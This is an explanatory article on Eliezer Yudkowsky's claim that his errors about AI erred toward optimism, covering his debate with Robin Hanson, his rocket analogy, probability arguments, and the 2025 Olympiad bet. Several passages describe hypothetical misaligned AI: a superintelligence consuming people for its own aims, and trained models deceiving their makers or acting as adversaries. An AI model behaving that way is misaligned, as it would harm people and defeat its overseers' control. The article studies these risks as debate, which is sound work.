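# Yudkowsky's claim that his errors about AI have erred toward optimism

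## What Yudkowsky said when told he might be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for about two decades that an artificial intelligence much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2001 he has worked on what researchers now call alignment, the research on how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In a 2023 talk, which a listener transcribed as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he described the task as shaping a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone".

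Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. Yudkowsky expects capabilities to advance faster than alignment. Companies train an AI by adjusting a vast number of parameters until its output scores well, and he thinks this gives them no control over the aims it ends up with. He usually compares this to natural selection, which optimized humans only for spreading their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. He thinks a superintelligence (his term for an AI that beats all of humanity at every mental task) with its own aims would use the world's matter for them, including the matter in people. For years he expected the final stage to be "foom", a very fast rise from modest AI to superintelligence, driven by an AI that improves itself.

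He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, stated the forecast as a conditional in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares said yes, if people build it with something like today's methods and understanding.

Many who hear this reply that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Some go through his argument and say where they think it fails, as Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, did in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Others question his record as a forecaster. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's track record on technological risk was "at best fairly mixed" and that he tended to state dramatic views with too much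 confidence. Garfinkel still thought the arguments worth reading and the risk worth very serious attention, but he saw no strong reason to give much weight to Yudkowsky's confidence.

People who call for humility usually go a step further than Garfinkel did. They argue that a man who is nearly certain of an unprecedented disaster has probably overlooked something, so he and anyone inclined to believe him should be less alarmed. This assumes that whatever he overlooked is good news, and Yudkowsky disputes that assumption in his reply.

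### The reply, from 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky had put parts of this reply in writing before the podcasts. In early September 2021 he took questions from anonymous invitees in a text chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Somebody asked how likely a sudden takeoff was. He answered by referring to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had proved "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" compared with the position he had argued then, which he called a very unpleasant surprise.

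Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the same surprise with Yudkowsky in a typed conversation that year, and made the best version of the humility objection that anyone put to him directly. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied heavily on self-improving AI, and that deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the method behind current systems) had then produced powerful capabilities without it. He argued that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming, Yudkowsky should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to understanding the danger. By the same reasoning, the chance of another surprise should make Yudkowsky less sure of his present argument, which rests on what happens when an AI gets very good at planning toward outcomes.

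Yudkowsky agreed that it was entirely reasonable to suspect another revolution before AGI. But he objected to assuming that it would bring particular benefits, which he called "conjuring expected good from nowhere", like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. When Ngo asked how likely some such "miracle" was to rescue us, Yudkowsky said less than 10%, though he said much of the reason was how unprepared people were to make use of a miracle if one came.

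Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Ngo had to show only that a surprise weakens an argument that AI will cause extinction. Yudkowsky was asking what we should expect once that argument is weakened, and we should expect safety only if safety was the default outcome.

In February 2023, Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*. Co-host Ryan Sean Adams asked him whether a good outcome was possible and what it would look like. "It looks like me being wrong," Yudkowsky said. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but it would have to be something that made the problem easier. He compared this with the first launch of a new rocket, where nobody expects a mistake to improve the flight. Later, co-host David Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost. Yudkowsky said he would keep fighting because he could still be wrong in a way that made the problem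 much easier than it looked.

On *Bankless*, the only source of hope Yudkowsky named was the possibility that he was wrong. He objected to people who rely on that hope without saying what mistake he might have made that would improve the outlook.

The remark about his own record came a few weeks later, in episode #368 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization", released on 30 March 2023. A little past the three-hour mark, Fridman asked whether ego helps or hinders a person who is trying to understand the world. Yudkowsky objected that talking about ego doesn't identify what separates good predictions from bad ones, and that people who spend all day asking whether they have too much of it get worse at predicting. He said they would do better to ask how they had thought about a question, whether that had worked, and whether to think that way again.

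Fridman pressed him, saying that when people are invested in an idea and others attack them for it, it becomes hard to say "I was wrong". Yudkowsky gave his debate with Hanson as a case where he had been wrong, but said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He explained that because he had been trying to sound reasonable compared with Hanson, he had failed to consider views even more extreme than the one people already called him extreme for.

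This diagnosis is convenient, because a forecaster who blames his misses on being too reasonable always has an excuse not to become more reasonable. But Yudkowsky did not make it up for Fridman. In his conversation with Ngo, he had already said that his root failure was letting himself be swayed by an audience "nodding along very seriously" to Hanson's arguments, when he should have asked how reality might depart from his beliefs in either direction. That standard is fair, and it also covers departures that would have made him look too gloomy.

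Yudkowsky's advice to ask what worked has a similar catch, because following it requires collecting old forecasts and scoring them. Garfinkel had done roughly that the year before, with a result unflattering to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky told Fridman that this is the right way to check one's thinking, so he can dispute the scoring, but he can't reasonably dismiss the exercise as a question about his personality.

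Yudkowsky sounded more regretful in the 2025 interviews around the book. He told Chris Williamson, host of the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, that he would love to be wrong. According to excerpts users posted under *foyle's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, he added that he had tried to arrange his life so that he could announce at any moment that he had been completely wrong and still support himself. As far as he knew, it was not yet time to make that announcement. In these excerpts he admits that he may be mistaken but does not say in which direction.

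In another interview from the book's launch, Yudkowsky distinguished predicting an endpoint from predicting its date. His example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could lead to nuclear weapons, but did not foresee that the first bomb would fall in August 1945. Yudkowsky said he could think of many people who had predicted an endpoint correctly, but nobody who had predicted the timing. This distinction gives him a defense against critics who point to dates he got wrong. It also weakens any credit he might claim for AI having advanced faster than he expected, because that was also an error about timing.

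### Two claims inside one paraphrase

People usually summarize Yudkowsky's response as something like "he may be wrong, but his errors about AI have erred toward optimism". An error toward optimism is a forecast that proved too hopeful, because the danger came sooner or the problem was harder than predicted. The summary paraphrases two remarks that Yudkowsky made separately, and they are very different kinds of claims.

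One claim is that an unknown mistake in the reasoning about a hard problem will probably make the problem harder. Somebody with a dreadful track record could say this and be right, because it depends on what hard problems are like and on how few ways there are to solve one by accident. The other claim is that Yudkowsky's own past errors about AI were mostly too hopeful. Reasoning about rockets can't establish that, because it requires comparing his dated predictions with what happened.

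The paraphrase also overstates both parts of his claim. On *Bankless* he said it would be surprising for a mistake to make the problem easier. Some mistakes might barely change the difficulty, so this is a weaker claim than saying a mistake would probably make the problem harder, and refuting the stronger claim doesn't refute his. The summarizers also added the word "mostly" to his claim about his record. Both in 2021 and on Fridman's show, he was comparing reality with one position in one debate. He was not tallying his forecasts, and any tally would have to include his predictions from the 1990s and 2000s.

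Yudkowsky came closest to linking his past errors to possible future ones in his conversation with Ngo. He explained that he had gone wrong about Hanson by concentrating on one interesting route to fast progress and missing a more boring one. He then said that if he was wrong about other things, it would be plausible for him to be wrong in similar ways. This is a modest inference about how he errs. His argument about self-improvement was correct, but progress came by a different route. It doesn't guarantee that the next boring development he misses will make the situation worse than he expected.

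### Three scales for hopeful and gloomy

"Too hopeful" is ambiguous until one says about what. Forecasts about dangerous AI can miss on at least three scales:

- **How fast capabilities grow.** The forecast was too hopeful if powerful AI came sooner than predicted, and too gloomy if it came later. (An investor would use the words the other way round. Here the measure is danger.)
- **How hard alignment is.** The forecast was too hopeful if it proved harder than predicted to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and too gloomy if it proved easier.
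- **How well society responds.** The forecast was too hopeful if governments, companies and the public did less than predicted, or did it worse, and too gloomy if they did better.

A single mistake can make a forecast too optimistic on one scale and too pessimistic on another. A forecaster in 2005 might predict that a machine able to do all of an accountant's work will arrive in 2040. She expects engineers to build it from scratch as a logical reasoner, and to find it nearly impossible to tell it what they want. But the machine might arrive in 2025 instead, because a company trained a program on millions of accountants' files. Having learned from people, the program might mostly understand what they mean by their instructions. Her one mistake about the method would then have made her too optimistic by fifteen years on capabilities and too pessimistic on alignment. The third scale could go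 either way, because regulators see the program early, when it goes on public sale, but half the economy may depend on it by the time they act.

Anyone keeping score for her can now report that her error ran toward optimism, or toward pessimism, and be telling the truth both times.

Yudkowsky considered a version of this in the 2021 chat, right after the line about the further side of himself. He wrote that the surprise had a "flip side". If systems could reach human level and somewhat beyond just by getting bigger, without improving themselves, it became more plausible that the world would spend a while with AI at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" before any foom began. He offers this surprise as his main example of bad news, because progress came more easily than he expected, which is bad on the first scale. But a pause before the part he feared most was possible good news, though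 he doubted it would help.

The third scale has its own problem, since a forecast can change the outcome. In a preface to the same chat, Yudkowsky relayed a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible won't try.

Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction rests mainly on the second scale, the difficulty of alignment. When a participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* asked whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he said technical, and added that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. His remark about the Hanson debate, which people quote in defense of his record, is about the first scale. A forecaster can be far too optimistic about when powerful AI will arrive and at the same time too pessimistic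 about how hard it is to control.

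## Does an unknown error make a problem harder?

On *Bankless*, Yudkowsky compared AI to a first rocket. He said it would be surprising if the builders' mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel and steer more easily than they had feared. He used the same comparison on Fridman's podcast. He accepts that things must be easier than he thinks for them to go well, but he sees no reason to expect that from an unknown mistake.

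Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People who build something complicated for the first time are wrong about some of it.
2. The thing works only if many parts of the plan hold up together, so a mistake about one of them rarely helps.
3. Making a superhuman AI safe is a first attempt at something complicated.
4. So it would be surprising if the mistakes nobody has found yet made it easier than the plan assumes.

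Mistakes rarely help when every step of a plan must succeed. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the planners overlooked an eleventh step with an 80% chance, the true figure is about 28%. Including a forgotten step can never raise the figure, because it means multiplying by a number no greater than one.

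But planners can also make mistakes that lead them to underestimate their chances. If one of the ten steps is unnecessary, the chance of success rises to about 39%. If they overlooked a second plan, independent of the first and just as good, the chance that at least one works is about 58%. So Yudkowsky is right about forgotten requirements, but whether he is right about unknown errors in general depends on how common such mistakes are. They are probably rare for a rocket, since the builders have only one rocket on the pad and seldom pay for unnecessary parts.

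Yudkowsky also worries that we will get only one attempt at superhuman AI. He said on *Bankless* that with 50 years and unlimited free retries, people could work out how to align an AI. He drew the rocket comparison again when SpaceX's Starship failed on its first launch later in 2023. A commenter on LessWrong objected that being unable to retry after a failure is different from being unable to experiment beforehand. The commenter asked how much more it costs to succeed the first time without having tested a rocket of that size. An extra 10% would be manageable, but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem. We can't learn from rockets which figure is closer for AI.

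### Whose error it is

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope replies that Yudkowsky wrongly casts himself as the engineer of a rocket. If an engineer argues that her rocket will work and is wrong about some part of it, we should think the launch less likely to succeed. Pope sees Yudkowsky instead as an outside commentator who argues that the rocket is doomed. If he is wrong about how rockets work, the launch looks more promising than it did when we believed him.

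While transcribing the podcast, Pope noticed another possible reading of Yudkowsky's sentence. Yudkowsky had just mentioned people who don't expect alignment to be all that hard, and he might have meant that the mistake was in their rocket. Pope dislikes rocket analogies for AI, but he agreed that an optimist who finds a mistake in her reasons should become less optimistic. However, he thought Yudkowsky was talking about himself, and he considered the remark, read that way, an extremely serious mistake.

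Pope's objection follows from conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability. What you believe now has to equal the average of what you expect to believe after seeing the evidence, with each possibility weighted by its chance. Suppose a woman is 95% sure of doom. One of her supporting arguments has a 30% chance of proving flawed, and if it holds up she will be 97% sure. Her belief after finding a flaw, x, has to satisfy

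0.95 = 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × x

which makes x about 0.90. She can't say that a flaw would leave her at 95%, still less that it would make her surer, without giving up one of the other numbers.

So Pope is right about the direction. But the example also shows that finding one unspecified flaw may change a very confident person's estimate only a little. Her estimated chance of survival nearly doubles, from 5% to just under 10%, but she still expects to die. Even if she would have been certain of doom had the argument held up, finding the flaw couldn't lower her estimate of doom below about 83%, because (0.95 − 0.7) / 0.3 is about 0.83. A bigger fall is possible only for someone who should have been less confident at the start. If she thinks doom would be 50% likely without the argument, and the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, she should be at most 85% sure of doom before finding the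 flaw.

To make their objection precise, people who tell Yudkowsky that he might be wrong would have to say how likely his argument is to fail and how much danger would remain if it did. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the danger would remain. He said on *Bankless* that we haven't done what it would take to earn a good outcome, and that this isn't a case where people get one by accident.

Pope could imagine one case in which finding a mistake should make a pessimist more pessimistic. Before looking at any evidence, someone might give humanity a one-in-a-million chance, then find enough encouraging arguments to raise it to one in ten thousand. If one of those arguments failed, she should lower her estimate. Pope saw no sign that Yudkowsky had reached his view this way, since Yudkowsky usually talks as though most of his beliefs about AI point toward danger.

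### Plans that disappoint

A commenter on Pope's post agreed that it would be bizarre for Yudkowsky to claim that being wrong only meant he should have been more confident, but thought Yudkowsky was making a different claim, about engineers. When a design doesn't work as planned, the engineer is typically disappointed, which implies that plans are typically too optimistic. The commenter wrote that "arguments aren't Bayesians", meaning that a plan can be biased in a predictable direction and the person judging it has to allow for that. The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky would be wrong on this point if engineers were well calibrated or pessimistic.

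The claim still holds in this version, but it is now about the plans of people who build AI, and anyone who knows that plans tend to fall short will already have given them lower odds. In the ten-step example, an outsider who suspects that the planners have forgotten something gives the plan a 28% chance from the start. When somebody finds the forgotten step, the planners have to lower their estimate from 35%, but the outsider doesn't change his. Yudkowsky has been allowing for unknown errors in other people's plans for two decades, so he can't lower their odds again for the same errors. A new obstacle should make him more pessimistic only if it is worse than what he had already allowed for.

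### Overlooked solutions

Another commenter under Pope's post pointed out that outside critics make a characteristic mistake of their own. To judge in advance how hard a rocket will be to build, a person has to think of both the problems and the solutions. If she sees that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship but not that somebody could invent better heat-resistant tiles, she will be too pessimistic.

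Someone replied that Yudkowsky had meant only the narrower point that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident without noticing. For example, it would be surprising if Thomas Edison had picked tungsten for his light bulb's filament without thinking hard about filaments, and in fact the change to tungsten took decades. The first commenter answered that this narrower point no longer fitted the *Bankless* conversation, which was about how hard the whole problem is and whether anyone will solve it.

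The other commenter granted that Yudkowsky had left something unsaid. Yudkowsky's reasoning seemed to be that if he is right, things are harder than people think, which is usual, and if he is wrong, they are easier than people think, which is unusual. But this treats Yudkowsky as one of the "people", and outside observers overestimate difficulty fairly often. It also matters which people we compare him with, because those who try to make AI systems capable may have a very different history of surprises from those who try to make them do what somebody wants.

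The point about accidents is true, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky much. Alignment researchers are looking for solutions on purpose, so a critic who thinks Yudkowsky has overlooked one needn't be counting on luck. One participant in the exchange named a candidate for the heat-resistant tile, pretraining from human feedback, which brings human preferences into a language model's training from the beginning. A method for today's language models is weak evidence about superhuman AI, but the proposal does answer Yudkowsky's complaint that people hope he has made a mistake without saying what it is.

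Some feared problems also turn out not to exist. Yudkowsky gave an example on *Bankless* just after the rocket comparison. Early in the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that this was incredibly unlikely, and they were correct, so nobody had to solve that problem. Yudkowsky told the story because he thinks nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. That may be a good reason to be afraid, but it is unrelated to how rarely mistakes help.

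### Machine learning and rockets

Pope also argues that machine learning is too unlike rocketry for the comparison to be very informative. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with little loss of performance, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would destroy the rocket. They can train copies of a model on separate tasks, record how each copy's parameters changed, and add the changes together to get one model that is good at several tasks. They can also join parts of different models without retraining them. A model usually still trains well if researchers double its size and change nothing else.

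A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that random changes are bad for neural networks too, and that rockets surely have plenty of modular parts. The objection is fair, since Pope's examples are changes that researchers chose and found to work. But a bad change often makes a network only slightly worse, when a comparable change to a rocket would make it explode.

The bigger problem with these examples is that they concern capabilities, or how well a model performs its tasks. Yudkowsky fears a machine that performs extremely well but has the wrong aims. If networks keep working when their makers get things wrong, the makers can build such a machine without understanding it. A mistake about its aims may then cause no visible failure along the way, whereas a mistake in rocket engineering can cause an explosion.

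Pope has another argument that does concern aims. In computer security, a defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because the attackers adapt. Pope thinks a training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because nobody is studying the method in order to defeat it. The reader who had answered him at length replied that the AI produced by training may be thinking about its makers even if the training process isn't. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and said that the task is to avoid creating one. They still disagreed about how much of the range of possible training setups leads to a safe AI. The reader thought only a small part of it does.

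The rocket comparison can't settle that disagreement. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leads readers to expect a lot of evidence, which the book doesn't provide. That complaint is fair about the rocket comparison, whether or not it is fair about the rest of the book. The comparison illustrates well how a mistake can ruin a plan, but we need evidence about AI to learn how often mistakes about AI do harm.

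### Being wrong in the same direction

A forecaster's past errors are one source of evidence. Yudkowsky told Fridman in episode #368 that the undignified thing is to be wrong repeatedly in the same direction.

Suppose a forecaster's errors are independent and equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic. The chance that five errors are all optimistic is then 1 in 32, or 1 in 16 if we would have found five pessimistic errors equally striking. A run like that suggests a bias, which she should correct for in her next forecast. If she predicted five AI milestones about four years too late, she should make her date for the sixth four years earlier. Her next error should then be equally likely to fall on either side.

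This makes a record of errors in one direction hard to use as an argument. If Yudkowsky erred toward optimism and has since corrected for it, his past errors give us no reason to expect his next one to be optimistic too. If he hasn't corrected for it, we should be more pessimistic than he is, but he is breaking his own rule.

Several misses with the same cause should also count as roughly one miss. Suppose the five forecasts were about translation, essays, programming, exams and drawing, and all five dates were too late because the forecaster had underrated neural networks, as Yudkowsky did. If the errors were independent, and each date was equally likely to be too early or too late, the chance that all five would be too late would be 1 in 32. But once the first forecast had failed because of a shared cause, the others were likely to fail too, so the chance was about 1 in 2.

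The correction applies only to the quantity the forecaster misjudged. An engineer who has underestimated her engines' thrust five times should raise her next estimate of thrust, but she has learned nothing about whether the heat shield will hold. Likewise, someone who underestimated how fast capabilities would grow should move his forecasts earlier, but he needs separate evidence to change his estimate of how hard alignment is.

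Pope argues that our sense of how hard alignment research is should come largely from ordinary machine learning research, where we have far more examples, and he counts Yudkowsky's mistake about GANs, a method for training image generators, against his judgment of alignment. The reader who answered him at length was inclined to agree about some alignment research, such as making a model reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but thought this was deeply distinct from other alignment questions, such as whether a model is deceiving us about how much it understands. Even if Pope is right, only the cause of an error carries over to alignment, and the error's direction may change, as it did for the forecaster of the accounting machine.

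## The examples in which reality went further than he predicted

### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's main example of his own error is his debate with Robin Hanson. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Both thought machine intelligence would transform the world, probably this century, and neither claimed to know the decade. They disagreed about how suddenly it would happen and how concentrated the gains would be.

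Yudkowsky predicted foom, in which a single AI, perhaps on a computer in somebody's basement, would become superhuman in weeks or hours. He guessed that about ten deep insights, or possibly just one or two, separated the AI of the time from a superhuman one. Hanson thought such insights were rare and that progress would come from thousands of small improvements. He expected AI projects to copy these from one another, so the whole economy would speed up together and no project would get far ahead.

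By 2017 Yudkowsky was saying that reality had gone further than he predicted. That year DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying any human games, and within three days it had surpassed what people had learned over centuries of play. His argument for a sudden leap in ability had relied mostly on self-improvement, but AlphaGo Zero made such a leap without it. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of such gains. Hanson called AlphaGo Zero a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool might improve quickly. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler design and more general abilities than he had argued for in his debate with Hanson.

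So Yudkowsky did err toward optimism about how quickly capabilities could grow without self-improvement. But he also claims that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, and Hanson was not wrong enough for that to be true.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) by searching the 700-page record of the debate for predictions that later events could test. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

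| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who came closer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
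| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much | Yes | Hanson, slightly, if language models matter more than Go programs |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Hanson, on the likelier reading |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky, though depending on how one weighs the topics, the two could be about even or Hanson could be far ahead.

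Computing power is the most damaging example for Yudkowsky. He had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Researchers usually date the deep learning boom from 2012, when graphics chips made it possible to build a much bigger image-recognition network, called AlexNet. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson had written in the debate that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

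Some commenters under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* were surprised that 1a3orn had scored the question about sharing in Hanson's favor. They pointed out that two language models can share what they have learned only by training on each other's output, and that companies mostly train each new system from scratch. One commenter thought it was clear so far only that short timelines and very general designs favored Yudkowsky, and that the importance of computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output favored Hanson.

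The claim about general designs is also hard to find in the original debate. Yudkowsky told Ngo he had argued to Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the record for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find this. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that an AI able to do biology research at a human level could learn many other jobs, but that is a prediction about how broad its abilities would be, not how simple its design would be.

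Others object that deep learning can't be placed on a scale from Hanson's views to Yudkowsky's, since it contradicts both in different ways. This seems right, because Hanson didn't expect one simple kind of network to do so many different things, and Yudkowsky didn't expect deep learning to need so much hardware and human writing.

The two surprises also have different consequences for safety. Governments can find and regulate large data centers, but nobody could have policed an AI in a basement. Yudkowsky now wants an international ban on the largest ones. So his mistake about computing power made him too pessimistic about what society could do.

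He conceded something similar in 2021, when he said that growth without self-improvement made it more plausible that AI would stay below superintelligence for a long time. That September he also told the investor Jaan Tallinn he was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go on to superintelligence. He was much less sure how far and how fast AI might rise before that from more computing power alone.

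Whoever won, the debate was about how AI develops, and its score doesn't show how hard alignment is.

### Neural networks and GPT-4

In 2007, Yudkowsky mocked neural networks as the stale idea people suggest when told to be original about AI. A year later, he dismissed the argument that they should become intelligent because they resemble the brain. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope cites this dismissal as a mistake, though a reader replied that Pope had misunderstood it. Anyone who stopped paying attention to neural networks because of Yudkowsky's essays would have missed the method that worked, even though resemblance to the brain may well be a poor reason to expect intelligence.

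In episode #368 of Fridman's podcast, Yudkowsky said he had been telling people that stacking more transformer layers wouldn't lead all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, was already past the point he had expected the method to reach. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

Yudkowsky suggested asking Gwern Branwen instead, a writer who had argued early on that networks would keep gaining abilities as they grew. Branwen has attributed this early view to following deep learning research much more closely and keeping a list of cases where a bigger network did better. If that is the explanation, Yudkowsky erred because he didn't look closely enough, which could have made him miss good news as easily as bad.

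His defenders say he expected neural networks to be unsafe, because nobody would understand what went on inside them, but never thought they couldn't work. They say his main mistake was about timing. Some add that the choice between neural networks and other methods was never central to his argument that AI is dangerous.

A listener transcribed another part of the interview under *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* on LessWrong. Yudkowsky told Fridman that GPT-4 seemed to be on the threshold of general intelligence, "neither here nor there". He said he had expected one more discovery after the transformer, and then something that was clearly a general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had probably taken the design of GPT-3 and used about 20 times as much computing power. The listener concluded that recent progress looked more like a slow takeoff than Yudkowsky had expected.

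Yudkowsky had not thought the method could produce a model as capable as GPT-4, so he had been too optimistic about capabilities. But GPT-4 arrived by smaller steps than he had expected, which gives people more warning, so he had been too pessimistic about how abrupt progress would be. He said on air that he was trying not to be wrong in the same way again, but he mentioned only the worrying possibility, that GPT-5 might be more clearly a general intelligence.

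Neural networks do bear directly on alignment, because engineers can't easily read their aims. If Yudkowsky expected engineers to build AI from parts they understood, the success of neural networks is a reason to think alignment is harder than he hoped. But like the accounting machine, these networks learn from people, so they learn a great deal about what people want.

Yudkowsky told Fridman that training a mind to predict human text doesn't make it human. One listener thought the system was more likely to turn out "extra human" than alien, because everything it learns from is human. We can't tell which of them is right from Yudkowsky's old mistake about neural networks. We would have to know what such training does to a system's aims.

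### The belief that a superintelligence would be good

The clearest error about alignment itself dates from Yudkowsky's youth. In the late 1990s he believed that a mind much smarter than ours would work out what was right and do it. So he thought the best thing anyone could do was build one quickly, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, for that purpose. He had considered that there might be no moral truth for the machine to find, but he reasoned that nothing would matter in that case, so he could ignore the possibility.

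He gave up this view over the next few years, and in 2008 he described the change in a series of autobiographical essays, now on LessWrong. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* covers the original mistake. He had come to think that a machine could be extremely good at reaching its goals, whatever they were, and that it would care about people only if somebody made it care. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that his early plan would have destroyed the world if it had worked.

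This is a very large error toward optimism about the difficulty of alignment, since he went from thinking the problem would solve itself to thinking it would probably kill us. But he changed his mind because of an argument. Nobody had built a superintelligence, and nobody has since, so there is no outcome to compare his prediction with. We can count his early belief as too hopeful only if we accept at least part of what he believes now. Most critics accept that part, because one can reject the idea that intelligence brings goodness and still expect engineers to manage the problem.

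The same story also fits Garfinkel's complaint, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, about dramatic views held too confidently. The young Yudkowsky was too hopeful, but he was also too sure of himself. Someone who learned from that overconfidence would hold his present view less firmly, but Yudkowsky mainly learned that making AI safe takes deliberate work.

### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

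Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects smoother AI progress than Yudkowsky does. In November 2021, the two discussed whether, by 2025, an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

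Christiano agreed that he had lost the main wager to Yudkowsky. Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart of Google DeepMind announced the result on 21 July 2025 in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), two days after OpenAI announced its own. Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post of the same title that both systems scored 35 points out of 42. They solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither system did.

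He had worked out in advance how much credit the winner deserved. A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that each person gave to what happened, and subtract one from the other. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. If Yudkowsky gained one bit, someone who had trusted the two equally would then give him twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano later thought that update was too strong, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

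Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he still gave a gold medal only about a 16% chance, so capabilities grew faster than his best guess. That would be an error toward optimism, though a small one, since events with a 16% chance happen about one time in six. Many others also thought a gold medal unlikely. One commenter on Christiano's post gave it 30%, though another thought that most people who worked in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. Christiano said he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view.

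Christiano had also said that a gold medal would lead him to raise his estimate of the chance that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He didn't think it would reveal much about the nature of intelligence, and he listed no change in his view of how hard alignment is.

AI mathematics has since gone far beyond the Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. It had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.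 OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September, and had released 706 significant results at once in October. Even so, a panel of expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Yudkowsky had named the Riemann hypothesis years earlier as a danger sign. The proof doesn't count for or against him as a forecaster, because naming a sign is different from predicting when it will appear.

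### From faster progress to harder alignment

When the proof came out, Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process may soon produce uranium that is. His explanation, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams thinks this may be right, but that AI could also solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

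In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) accepts that powerful AI is coming soon but denies that this makes doom more likely. He argues that we were lucky AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world by itself. He adds that we haven't seen one of the failures pessimists feared, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behavior doesn't.

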